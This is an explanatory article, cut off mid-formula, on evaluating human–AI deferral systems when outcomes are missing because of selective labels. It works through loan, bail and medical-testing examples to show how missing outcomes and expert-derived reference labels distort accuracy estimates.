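# Selective labels and counterfactual evaluation of human–AI deferral systems

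## Deferral systems and the outcomes missing from their records

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model decides some cases and passes the rest to a human expert. A function called the deferral rule sends each case to one or the other. Online merchants use these systems to stop fraud, because a model can screen thousands of purchases a day while human analysts have time for only a few. Social-media platforms use them to moderate posts. The usual measure of success is team accuracy, the share of all cases that the model and expert together decide correctly under the deferral rule.

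Computing that share requires the right answer for every case, which records of past decisions often lack. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The records contain an outcome only if a past decision allowed someone to observe it. Work on the problem draws on machine learning and on causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different decision.

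### The loss of a deferral system

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe a deferral system as a triplet (f, g, h). Here f is the model, h is the expert and g is the deferral rule. For a case with recorded features X, the model decides if g(X) = 0 and the expert decides if g(X) = 1. Write Y for the correct answer, and Z for whatever the expert can see and the model cannot, such as how ill a patient looks. The expected loss of the system is then

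L(f, g) = E[ (1 − g(X)) · loss(f(X), Y) + g(X) · loss(h(X, Z), Y) ]

where E stands for the average over all cases. The first term is the model's loss on the cases it keeps, and the second is the expert's loss on the cases it defers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, team accuracy is simply 1 − L. Suppose a model keeps 70 of 100 scans and reads 63 of them correctly, and a radiologist reads 24 of the other 30 correctly. Team accuracy is 87%.

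The expert's term distinguishes this set-up from rejection learning, an older one in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty per case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* and showed that rejection learning is the special case in which the expert has the same loss on every case. Real experts' losses vary from case to case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A rejection learner would pass those cases to the doctor, which is a mistake if the doctor does even worse on them.

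*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the best possible deferral rule when all errors count equally. The system should defer on an input x if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable answer given x. For example, if the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being right, the system should defer if the expert is right on 80% of such cases, and let the model answer if the expert is right on only 60%.

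### What learning to defer asks of its data

Estimating how often an expert is right on a given kind of case requires cases that record both the expert's answer and the true one. The standard methods therefore start from data that include both for every case. Mozannar and Sontag assume for most of their paper a training set of triples (x, y, m), where y is the true label and m is the expert's prediction. The loss that Madras and colleagues minimise also requires both y and m. A condition that is easier to miss is that y must come from a source other than the expert being evaluated.

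Very few organisations have a table like this, so the early experiments simulated the expert. Madras and colleagues, citing the difficulty of obtaining real decision data, trained a second classifier to stand in for the human. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, they gave this simulated expert one extra fact, whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, and its error rate was 24%, against 29% for the baseline model. For an image-recognition task with ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was always right on some classes and guessed at random on the others. These experiments are good evidence that the algorithms work once the triples exist, but they don't show how a bank or a hospital would get them.

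*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses fraud detection to explain why most organisations can't have people review every case. Analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones that are hardest for the model. Reviewing the rest only to produce training data would go far beyond the work the business hired them to do. Having several experts adds to the workload, since some methods require a prediction from each expert on each case. If all n analysts review every deferred purchase, the team's capacity falls by a factor of n.

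One way to handle missing expert predictions is to fill them in with a model. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with images that crowdworkers had annotated. They had about 5,000 images with a simulated annotator's answer, drawn from the real crowdworkers' responses, and 50,000 without. They trained a helper model on the smaller set to predict when the annotator erred, then used it to fill in the larger one. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a baseline that compared separate confidence estimates for classifier and annotator. But the annotated images were a random half of a standard test set, so they resembled the images without annotations. Leitão and colleagues point out that the method becomes unreliable when the two sets differ, as they will wherever a deferral rule chose which cases the humans saw. A helper trained on the hardest 5% of purchases has little evidence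 about how humans would judge the easy 95%. An organisation that already runs a deferral system therefore can't simply retrain it on its own logs. Research on this problem continues, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists among its references a 2025 conference paper on learning to defer with missing expert annotations.

Researchers can pay experts for missing predictions, but true labels are harder to get. In many datasets, the true label is itself an expert's opinion. For example, Mozannar and Sontag also test their method on chest X-rays with training labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. "Reference label" is the neutral term for the label treated as correct when accuracy is computed, whatever its source. In lending, bail and fraud, a large part of the cases have no label at all.

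### Potential outcomes and selective labels

In causal inference, a potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. A loan applicant has one potential outcome if the lender grants the loan, Y(grant), and another if the lender refuses, Y(refuse). The lender makes one decision, so at most one of the two occurs. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) spells out an assumption behind this notation, which is that the outcome depends on the decision applied to the case, not on who or what made the decision or on what happened to other cases. Under this assumption, a borrower who would default on a loan approved by a human officer would also default on the same loan approved by software.

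Selective labels arise when a single decision opens the view onto the potential outcome of interest:

- A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases the defendant.
- A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan.
- A child-welfare agency learns whether an investigation would end with a child's removal from home only if a hotline worker refers the call for investigation.

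A model trained on such records makes predictions for a narrower group than its designers intended. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses this as a difference between two probabilities. The designers want P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome for anyone with features X. The records allow them to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability among people with those features for whom the human decision D allowed the outcome to be observed. In the paper's hotline data, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the outcome is missing for every call that a worker screened out.

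Not every task has this problem. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish targets that depend on the decision from targets that don't. Laboratory studies of human–AI teams often use targets that don't, such as the calorie content of a meal, which is the same whatever a person or a model guesses. In medical testing, ordering a mammogram doesn't affect whether the patient has cancer, but it does affect the recorded diagnosis, which is what a model learns from.

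Selective labels are easy to confuse with bandit feedback, in which each record shows the result of the action taken and of no other action. (The term comes from gambling machines, where a player sees only the payout of the lever pulled.) When a doctor prescribes one of two drugs, for example, every patient's record has a result, but no record shows how the same patient would have done on the other drug. In lending, D'Amour notes, the outcome under refusal has a known, fixed value, so analysts ignore it. The record of a granted loan therefore shows whether granting or refusing was the correct decision, depending on whether the borrower defaulted, but the record of a refused application does not. Lending or fraud records can still be written in the bandit form. Leitão and colleagues describe a proposal by Gao and others to give every declined purchase a reward of zero and every accepted one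 a profit or a loss, and then learn from the rewards.

The hotline can belong to either group, depending on the question. If the agency wants to know which investigations would end in removal, it has selective labels. If it wants to know what would happen to a child without an investigation, both potential outcomes vary from child to child, and an investigation may change the risk. Guerdan and colleagues say the developers of the Allegheny screening tool wanted to predict the second quantity, the risk before any intervention. Evaluators should decide which question they are asking before choosing a method.

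With either kind of record, the evaluator's task is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new decision rule would perform using data produced by a different one. Someone evaluating a deferral system for a bank, for example, usually has only records from loan officers who decided every application themselves.

The problem arose in several fields before it had its current name. In diagnostic medicine it appeared as verification bias. Doctors send patients with a positive screening result for the definitive examination more often than patients with a negative one, so a study of examined patients alone gives a biased estimate of the screening test's accuracy. Credit scorers faced the problem because they built their scores from the repayment of accepted applicants and had no outcomes for refused ones. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman published a statistical correction for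 non-random samples. The phrase "selective labels" came much later. D’Amour credits it to *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), which used data from criminal justice, health care and insurance and proposed contraction, a comparison method that uses differences between human decision-makers. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit that paper and a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and others from the same year with formalising the problem.

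### The assumptions that replace missing outcomes

Calculation cannot recover an outcome that never occurred, so every method for evaluating a deferral system on records with missing outcomes has to rely on an assumption about those cases. A few terms describe these assumptions.

In a set of 200 hotline calls with identical recorded features, workers referred 50 for investigation. The propensity is the probability that the past decision-maker chose a given action for a case with given recorded features, here 50/200, or 0.25. If 10 of the 50 investigations ended with a child's removal, whether the same 20% applies to the other 150 calls depends on why the workers chose those 50. If the choice depended only on which worker happened to answer the phone, the investigated calls are a fair sample, and about 30 of the other 150 would also have ended in removal if investigated. The calls would then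 satisfy ignorability, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, the past decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

If the workers referred calls in which the caller sounded frightened, and nobody recorded the fear, the 150 are probably safer than the 50, which would make the estimate of 30 too high. This failure is called unobserved confounding. It occurs when experts act on information that affects the outcome but is not in the records. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give a medical example in which a doctor orders a test for a patient who looks sick or is in pain, and the data contain neither fact. Ignorability can't be checked from the records, because the check would need the missing outcomes.

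Ignorability is an especially awkward assumption for deferral systems, because a main reason to defer to a human is that the human knows things the model doesn't. Both Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag include this extra information in their set-ups. If experts used it in their past decisions and it bears on the outcome, ignorability fails. Guerdan and colleagues observe that private information is harmless in tasks where the decision doesn't affect the target, and in those tasks it can simply help the team. Under selective labels, an evaluation that assumes the recorded features capture everything relevant becomes less trustworthy as the case for having an expert gets stronger.

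Overlap, a separate condition, requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action. It can fail even when the records contain everything the expert saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that New Hampshire may deny bail to people arrested for murder. If no judge releases such defendants, the data don't show what happens when they are released. A model will still produce risk scores for them, but by extrapolating from other people. De-Arteaga and colleagues think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. Experts will usually find some kinds of cases so easy to refuse that those cases never get a label.

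A quantity is point identified if the data and assumptions determine its exact value, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a range. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer, so diagnosed women make up about 1.5% of the whole group. The records are consistent with any overall cancer rate from 1.5%, if none of the untested women had cancer, to about 50.5%, if all of them did. Ruling out the implausibly high rates requires knowledge from outside the data. Balachandar and colleagues set the overall rate at 2%, in line with published cancer statistics. Under that assumption, the rate among untested women is point identified at roughly 1%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed 2%, and it doesn't show which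 of the untested women have cancer.

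## Finding which outcomes are missing and how far accuracy figures mislead

The first step in evaluating a deferral system is to list what the organisation recorded for each action that an officer, doctor or model could have taken: the outcome, the expert's judgement, the model's output, and the information the decision-maker had at the time. Ignorability and overlap are assumptions about the missing records, so it helps to know which records are missing, how many there are, and who or what caused them to be missing.

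### Four patterns of missing records

In lending, bail and child-welfare screening, a refusal leaves the outcome missing, but the decision is still recorded. The hotline data that De-Arteaga and colleagues used, for example, contain 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables and the worker's decision for each. An analyst can therefore use standard methods to test a model that predicts the workers' decisions, but not one that predicts which children went into out-of-home placement within 730 days.

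A database may store a missing outcome as a zero instead of a blank. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as Y = Z · Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision-maker selected the case and 0 if not. A zero in Y can therefore mean that the event didn't happen or that the outcome wasn't observed. If the event is default, anyone who averages Y without checking Z counts every refused applicant as a borrower who didn't default.

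With bandit feedback, the missing outcome is the one that would have followed the treatment the doctor didn't choose. For example, doctors and families may withdraw life support from a patient who is comatose after a cardiac arrest and seems unlikely to recover. The patient's death doesn't show whether he or she would have woken up with continued treatment. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), a decision to limit treatment or another terminal event, such as organ failure, made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. A common shortcut is to count all such patients as bad outcomes. Shen and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on those labels mostly learns when doctors limited treatment in the past, rather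 than which patients could have recovered.

Disease status is often known only for patients whom doctors tested, as with mammograms in the UK Biobank, and those patients are usually not representative of untested patients.

A running deferral system also leaves expert judgements missing, because no expert looks at the cases the model decides. If a fraud model approves a purchase and the cardholder later disputes it, the merchant learns that the model was wrong, but not whether an analyst would have caught the fraud. An engineer can run a stored model on any old case if the company kept the inputs, but only an analyst can supply the missing judgement. A purchase that the model declined by itself has neither an outcome nor an expert's answer.

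Which outcomes are missing also changes over time. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a setting in which a lender or court publishes a model, the population responds to it, and the lender or court then observes labels only for the people it accepts. Changing the model can change both who applies and whose outcomes are observed. The inventory should therefore record which version of the decision rule was in use when each case arrived.

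### A loan example with known answers

Real records don't come with the missing answers, so an invented example is the easiest way to see how much damage the gaps do. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and its recorded features divide them into two groups:

- Group A has 600 applications, of which 10% would default. The officer approves 540 of them at random.
- Group B has 400 applications. The officer uses a cue that isn't in the records, perhaps something an applicant mentioned in conversation, and approves 200. Of those, 20 default. Of the 200 refused, 120 would have defaulted.

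| Group | Officer's decision | Applications | Would repay | Would default | Outcome in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 540 | 486 | 54 | Yes |
| A | Refuse | 60 | 54 | 6 | No |
| B | Approve | 200 | 180 | 20 | Yes |
| B | Refuse | 200 | 80 | 120 | No |

A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The bank wants to compare three systems. In the first, the officer decides every application. In the second, a model approves everyone. The third is a team whose deferral rule gives Group A to the model and Group B to the officer.

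| System | Correct on the 740 labelled cases | Correct on the 260 refused cases | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 666 (90%) | 126 | 792 (79.2%) |
| Model | 666 (90%) | 134 | 800 (80.0%) |
| Team | 666 (90%) | 174 | 840 (84.0%) |

The team gets 48 more cases right than the officer and 40 more than the model, but an evaluator who looked only at the labelled cases would conclude that deferral has no benefit. All three systems approve every applicant who has a recorded outcome, so they are right about the same 666 people. The officer's skill is in refusing the right people in Group B, and the records have no outcomes for the people the officer refused.

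The 90% is correct as the share of the officer's approved loans that were repaid, but reporting it as accuracy is a mistake.

Filling in the missing outcomes by treating every refused applicant as a defaulter, on the assumption that the officer had a reason to refuse, makes the accuracy figures more misleading here. It counts all of the officer's refusals as correct, so the officer scores 92.6%, the team 86.6% and the model 66.6%, even though the officer is the least accurate of the three.

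### Choosing what to estimate

Accuracy counts a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted, which the bank cannot observe. The bank's earnings can be calculated without that information. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100, a default costs $500 and a refusal earns nothing. The officer's 666 repaid loans and 74 defaults then earned the bank 666 × $100 − 74 × $500 = $29,600. The evaluator can compute this from the bank's ledger without assuming anything about refused applicants.

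The ledger isn't enough to value the other two systems, because both would lend to people the officer refused. With the true values from the example, the team would earn $32,000 and the model would lose $20,000. Although the model is slightly more accurate than the officer, it would leave the bank almost $50,000 worse off. Accuracy treats a default and a missed good loan as equally bad, but a default costs five times as much with these payoffs.

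*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same alternative for bail. An evaluation can assign a loss to each final outcome, such as a failure to appear in court, and a separate loss to the decision to detain. The loss from detention is not zero, so someone has to choose a number for it. Evaluators can then compute the realised reward of past decisions from the records. This measures only what the judges did, so it does not show whether another rule would have done better.

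Comparing two systems takes less information than scoring either of them. Where they make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, and the case cancels out. Where they differ on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. If two systems disagree on a share d of all cases, and the first is right on a share p of those, then

accuracy of the first − accuracy of the second = d × (2p − 1)

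The team and the officer disagree only on the 60 refused applications in Group A. Here d = 0.06 and p = 0.9, because 54 of the 60 applicants would repay, so the difference is 4.8 percentage points. The team and the model disagree only on the 200 refused applications in Group B, where d = 0.2 and p = 0.6, so the difference is 4.0 points. None of these 260 applications has an outcome, which is why the labelled cases produced an exact tie.

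The bank could show that the team beats the officer long before it could show that the team beats the model. The officer refused the 60 applicants in Group A at random, so the 540 approved applicants in that group are a fair guide to them. This is not true of Group B, where the officer turned down 200 applicants because of the unrecorded cue. A sensible check before any estimation is to list the cases on which the candidate systems disagree and count how many have an outcome, since even a large labelled dataset is little help if it contains none of those cases.

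The exact tie also depends on the model never refusing anyone. A new model that refuses some of the approved applicants gets an unfair advantage over the officer, because its correct refusals count in the test while the officer's are missing from it. Fertility clinics have this problem when they compare methods of selecting embryos, because they learn how an embryo develops in the womb only if they transfer it. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two models that are each right on 70% of all embryos. On the embryos that model 1 selected, model 1 was right on 60% and model 2 on 71% when the correlation between their scores was 0.25. When the correlation was 0.95, the figures were 61% and 63%. Stricter selection increases the bias, so at a clinic that selects very strictly, an AI model is more likely to appear better than the humans when it isn't. A deferral rule built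 on such a comparison would send the expert too few cases.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard treatment of verification bias in 1983. The relevant measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan:

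- The scan is abnormal for 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
- The scan is normal for 400 people. Of these, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5.

Among biopsied patients, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer and normal for 35 of the 60 without it, for a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had biopsies, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes corrected for this kind of gap by applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Here, that gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. Estimated sensitivity falls to 57%, meaning the scan misses more than four in ten cancers, and estimated specificity rises to 91%.

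That calculation is valid only if doctors chose patients for biopsy by the scan result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the predictive values, such as the 67% chance of cancer after an abnormal scan, are then already unbiased among the biopsied patients. If doctors also used other patient information, the predictive values are biased too. For example, if the 40 people with normal scans who had biopsies were chosen because they had felt a lump, their cancer rate of 5 in 40 would overstate the rate among the other 360. The officer's unrecorded cue in Group B causes the same problem.

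Researchers were slow to notice the problem in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26%. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%. The studies had passed peer review, but these counts are old and are weak evidence of how common the error is today.

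### How large the errors are for machine-learning models

Researchers often report a predictive model's AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that knew every patient's exact risk. Its true accuracy was 0.75 and its true AUROC 0.84. They then removed labels in several ways while leaving the model alone:

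| Which cases kept their labels | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The direction of the error depends on who selects the cases. The model looks too good if experts approve only the clear cases, because the labelled set is then easy, and too bad if labels come mainly from the harder cases that a deferral rule sent to humans because the model was unsure. Corbin and colleagues point out that accuracy held steady in the last two rows only because their model happened to be equally good on positives and negatives. In the same two scenarios, the model's predicted risks appeared too high or too low,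 although they were exactly right.

Corbin and colleagues also simulated what happens after a hospital deploys a model, using three models trained on Stanford medical records to predict whether a blood test (hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) will come back abnormal. An alert tells clinicians not to order tests with a predictable result. A test that nobody runs produces no label, so the cases that are easiest to predict disappear from the data. The AUROC on the remaining tests was as much as 20% below the true value, which Corbin and colleagues think could lead a hospital to scrap a model that works. The simulation deleted the label whenever an alert fired, but real clinicians ignore some alerts, so a hospital would keep more labels and probably see a smaller drop.

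Both experiments relied on simulated selection. Credit is one of the few fields where researchers can check the error against real outcomes that would otherwise be missing, because a lender can approve some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo. Monedo accepted 39,579 of them through its usual process, and 39% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind. Of the 1,967 applicants it approved at random, 66% did.

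The 39% and 66% rates don't quite fit the rest of the file. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants in the file had gone bad, the overall rate would be about 58%, not 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues say that Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, which suggests that the file includes only some of the refusals. The gap between the two rates is good evidence that refused applicants were much riskier, but combining it with the file's counts would not give a reliable estimate of how much riskier.

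The size of the resulting error depended on the measure. AUROC estimates from accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12 compared with the random sample. The measure closest to what a lender cares about is the share of bad loans among the 20–40% of applicants that the model rates safest, and its typical error was under 4 percentage points. The error on that measure was much larger in the paper's simulation, where the estimate was 1% bad loans and the true figure was 21%. The real-data error is the better guide to practice, although it comes from one lender.

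Clinical researchers often count untested patients as healthy instead of dropping them from the data. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied the effect of this when doctors test some groups less than others. They call any difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and call it "undertesting" when the groups' rates differ among patients at the same risk. Undertesting is harmful if it leads to missed diagnoses, because the training data then label sick people in one group as healthy.

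One simulation compared how well a model ranked patients within two groups, one at higher risk than the other. When doctors undertested the high-risk group, the gap in AUROC between the groups grew with the amount of undertesting. When doctors undertested the low-risk group, the gap stayed at 0.01 or less, because that group had few sick patients to miss. To judge how much unequal testing affects the gap, an evaluator therefore needs to know which group is at higher risk, and labels that count untested patients as healthy are a poor source for that.

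Chang and colleagues then looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, by comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues say this difference doesn't prove undertesting, because they compared overall rates rather than rates among patients of equal risk.

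### When selection reverses a model's ranking

In all of these studies the models still ranked patients better than chance, even where the reported score was wrong. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) argue that selective testing can reverse a ranking. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the syndrome clearly, but unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients.

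In this argument, disease has a part that is visible on the ECG and a part that is hidden. Doctors catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and those worries are often justified. So among tested patients, a normal ECG is associated with hidden disease, even though the two are unrelated in the population as a whole. A model trained only on ECGs from tested patients will learn to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign.

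The settings of the paper's simulation show how strong this can be. About 32% of patients have hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among the rest, the chance of visible disease rises from 5% with the most normal ECG to 35% with the most abnormal one. A warning sign outside the ECG appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign. Without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal ECG, rising to 90% of those with the most abnormal. Working through these probabilities gives the following rates of disease:

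| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested row perfectly would rank the untested patients backwards, with an AUROC of 0.38 among them in the simulation. The reversal required both selective testing and disease that the ECG can't show. With testing fully targeted in this way, AUROC fell below chance once hidden disease made up about 35–40% of all cases. Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs didn't help, because the data didn't include the warning sign.

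Schubert and colleagues then looked for the effect in records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Doctors had catheterised patients in 2,437 visits, and in another 65,854 visits patients had neither a catheter nor a stress test. The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery within ten days. AUROC in that group was between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked their scores against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

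This comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients. Predicting that a doctor will insert a stent is a different task from predicting a cardiac event, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other without any help from selection. A second set of models allows a cleaner comparison. Schubert and colleagues trained these on patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries, also done through a catheter), with a separate model for each form of the syndrome. They then tested each model at the first hospital against 30-day cardiac events in both groups:

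| What the model learned to predict | AUROC, catheterised | AUROC, untested |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

When the outcome is held fixed, none of the three models goes from above chance among tested patients to below chance among untested ones. The unstable-angina model already did worse than chance among catheterised patients, and the blocked-artery model did better among the untested. The choice of training target made more difference than whether patients had been tested. This fits the part of the argument about hidden disease, since the model trained on the condition an ECG often misses did worst. It gives weaker support to the claim that moving to untested patients caused the reversal in the first three models. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that even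 the fixed-outcome comparison is complicated, because catheterised patients often receive treatment that prevents later events, while events among untested patients may result from a missed diagnosis.

The practical finding for someone evaluating a deferral system is the same however that question is settled. An emergency department would want such a model for patients who haven't been tested yet. An evaluator who saw only the scores of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients would have had no warning that, among untested patients, those the model rated safest would have more cardiac events than those it rated most at risk.

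## Measuring experts when the reference labels come from experts

Some tasks never produce an outcome that shows who was right. A moderator decides whether a post is toxic, and no later event confirms it. A radiologist reports a shadow on an X-ray, and often nobody takes a biopsy. Evaluators in these fields usually use an expert's opinion as the reference label. Every case then has a label, but the accuracy figures depend on who gave the opinion and whether that person makes the same mistakes as the expert and the model under test.

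### Labels from the expert's own decisions

The cheapest source of labels is the file of past decisions. An expert scored against those decisions gets 100% if they are the expert's own, however bad they were. Suppose an evaluator at the bank counts the officer's decision as the correct answer for all 1,000 loan applications:

| System | Score against the officer's decisions | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
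| Officer | 100% | 79.2% |
| Team | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Model | 74.0% | 80.0% |

The officer ranks first even though they are the least accurate of the three. The team loses points only for the 60 applicants in Group A whom the officer refused and the model approved, although 54 of them would have repaid.

A deferral rule trained on these labels learns to defer every case. The expert's answer is the label, so the expert always counts as right and Mozannar and Sontag's condition for deferring always holds. If the bank adds a penalty for each deferral, the rule will assign the model the cases where the model can predict the officer's decision reliably enough. This saves the officer time but can't improve on the officer's judgement.

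The shortcut of recording a bad outcome for every cardiac-arrest patient whose treatment doctors limited is a milder version of the same practice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, point out that this is contradictory if the model is meant to improve decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) also rejects past decisions as a gold standard and uses them as labels only where experts are consistent.

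### Labels from other experts

Asking a second expert removes the circularity but brings in the second expert's mistakes. Take a yes/no judgement. The expert under test is right on a share a of cases and the reference reader on a share r. Assume that their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to err on a case because the other did. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is

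score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

A reader who is 90% accurate therefore scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% against labels from another such reader. Against the same labels, a model that is 95% accurate scores 86%, and a perfect model would score only 90%.

These scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly. Independent errors shrink every true difference by the factor 2r − 1, here from 5 points to 4. The ranking can change once a model has learned the reference reader's habits. A model that reproduces all of that reader's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100% despite a true accuracy of 90%, and beats the better model by 14 points. Developers risk something close to this whenever the same readers label both the training and test sets. A score clearly above the reference reader's accuracy is a warning sign, because independent errors can't produce it.

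Without an assumption about shared errors, we can infer much less from a score. A model that scores 86% disagrees with the reference reader on 14% of cases, and the reader is wrong on 10% of all cases. If the reader is right in every disagreement, the model's accuracy is 76%. If the disagreements include all of the reader's errors, it is 96%.

Many projects use the majority opinion of a panel as the reference label. A majority of three independent readers, each 90% accurate, is right 97.2% of the time, so it makes a better label than any one of them. But each member's own vote counts toward the label, so a member disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues take the other view, which happens in 9% of cases.

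| Who is scored | True accuracy | Reference label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 90% | One other reader | 82% |
| Model with independent errors | 95% | One reader | 86% |
| Model that copies the reader | 90% | The same reader | 100% |
| Panel member | 90% | Majority of three | 91% |
| Reader outside the panel | 90% | Majority of three | 87.8% |

A new model is outside the panel too. It would need a true accuracy of about 93.4% to match the member's 91%.

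The bias can therefore favour experts on the panel over the model, or a model trained on the panel's labels over experts who weren't on it. A deferral rule learned from such scores will send the experts too many cases or too few. Leaving out a member's own vote fixes part of the problem. The member gets 82% when scored against each colleague in turn, the same as the outsider.

An analyst also has to choose how to combine the opinions. Schoeffer and colleagues had 38 leading specialists review patients who died after doctors withdrew life support following a cardiac arrest. For 1,428 of these patients, three specialists each estimated the chance of awakening if treatment had continued. The researchers built ten models that differed only in how they handled patients without a known outcome. On patients whose outcome was known, the ten models performed almost identically, with AUROCs between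 0.921 and 0.927.

The models differed greatly on the patients who had died after withdrawal of treatment. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing treatment. A model trained on the most optimistic of the three expert opinions would have placed 0.6% of these patients below that threshold. A model that weighted the three opinions equally would have placed 6.7% below it, and a model that assumed every withdrawal was correct would have placed 52% below it. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models' good performance on known outcomes was no reason to prefer one set of labels over another.

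### Estimating labels and error rates together

If several experts judge the same cases, an analyst can estimate how accurate each one is without deciding in advance who is right. Latent-class models do this by treating the true answer as a hidden variable that explains the pattern of agreement. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Kałuża, Janusz and Ślęzak (2023), in *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations*, set out the yes/no version, which treats each expert like a medical test, with a sensitivity for yes cases and a specificity for no cases. The analyst proceeds as follows:

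1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the answer to each case.
2. Use the current guesses to compute each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the overall share p of yes cases.
3. Use those rates to compute, for each case, the probability μ that the true answer is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' theorem:

μ = p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × B)

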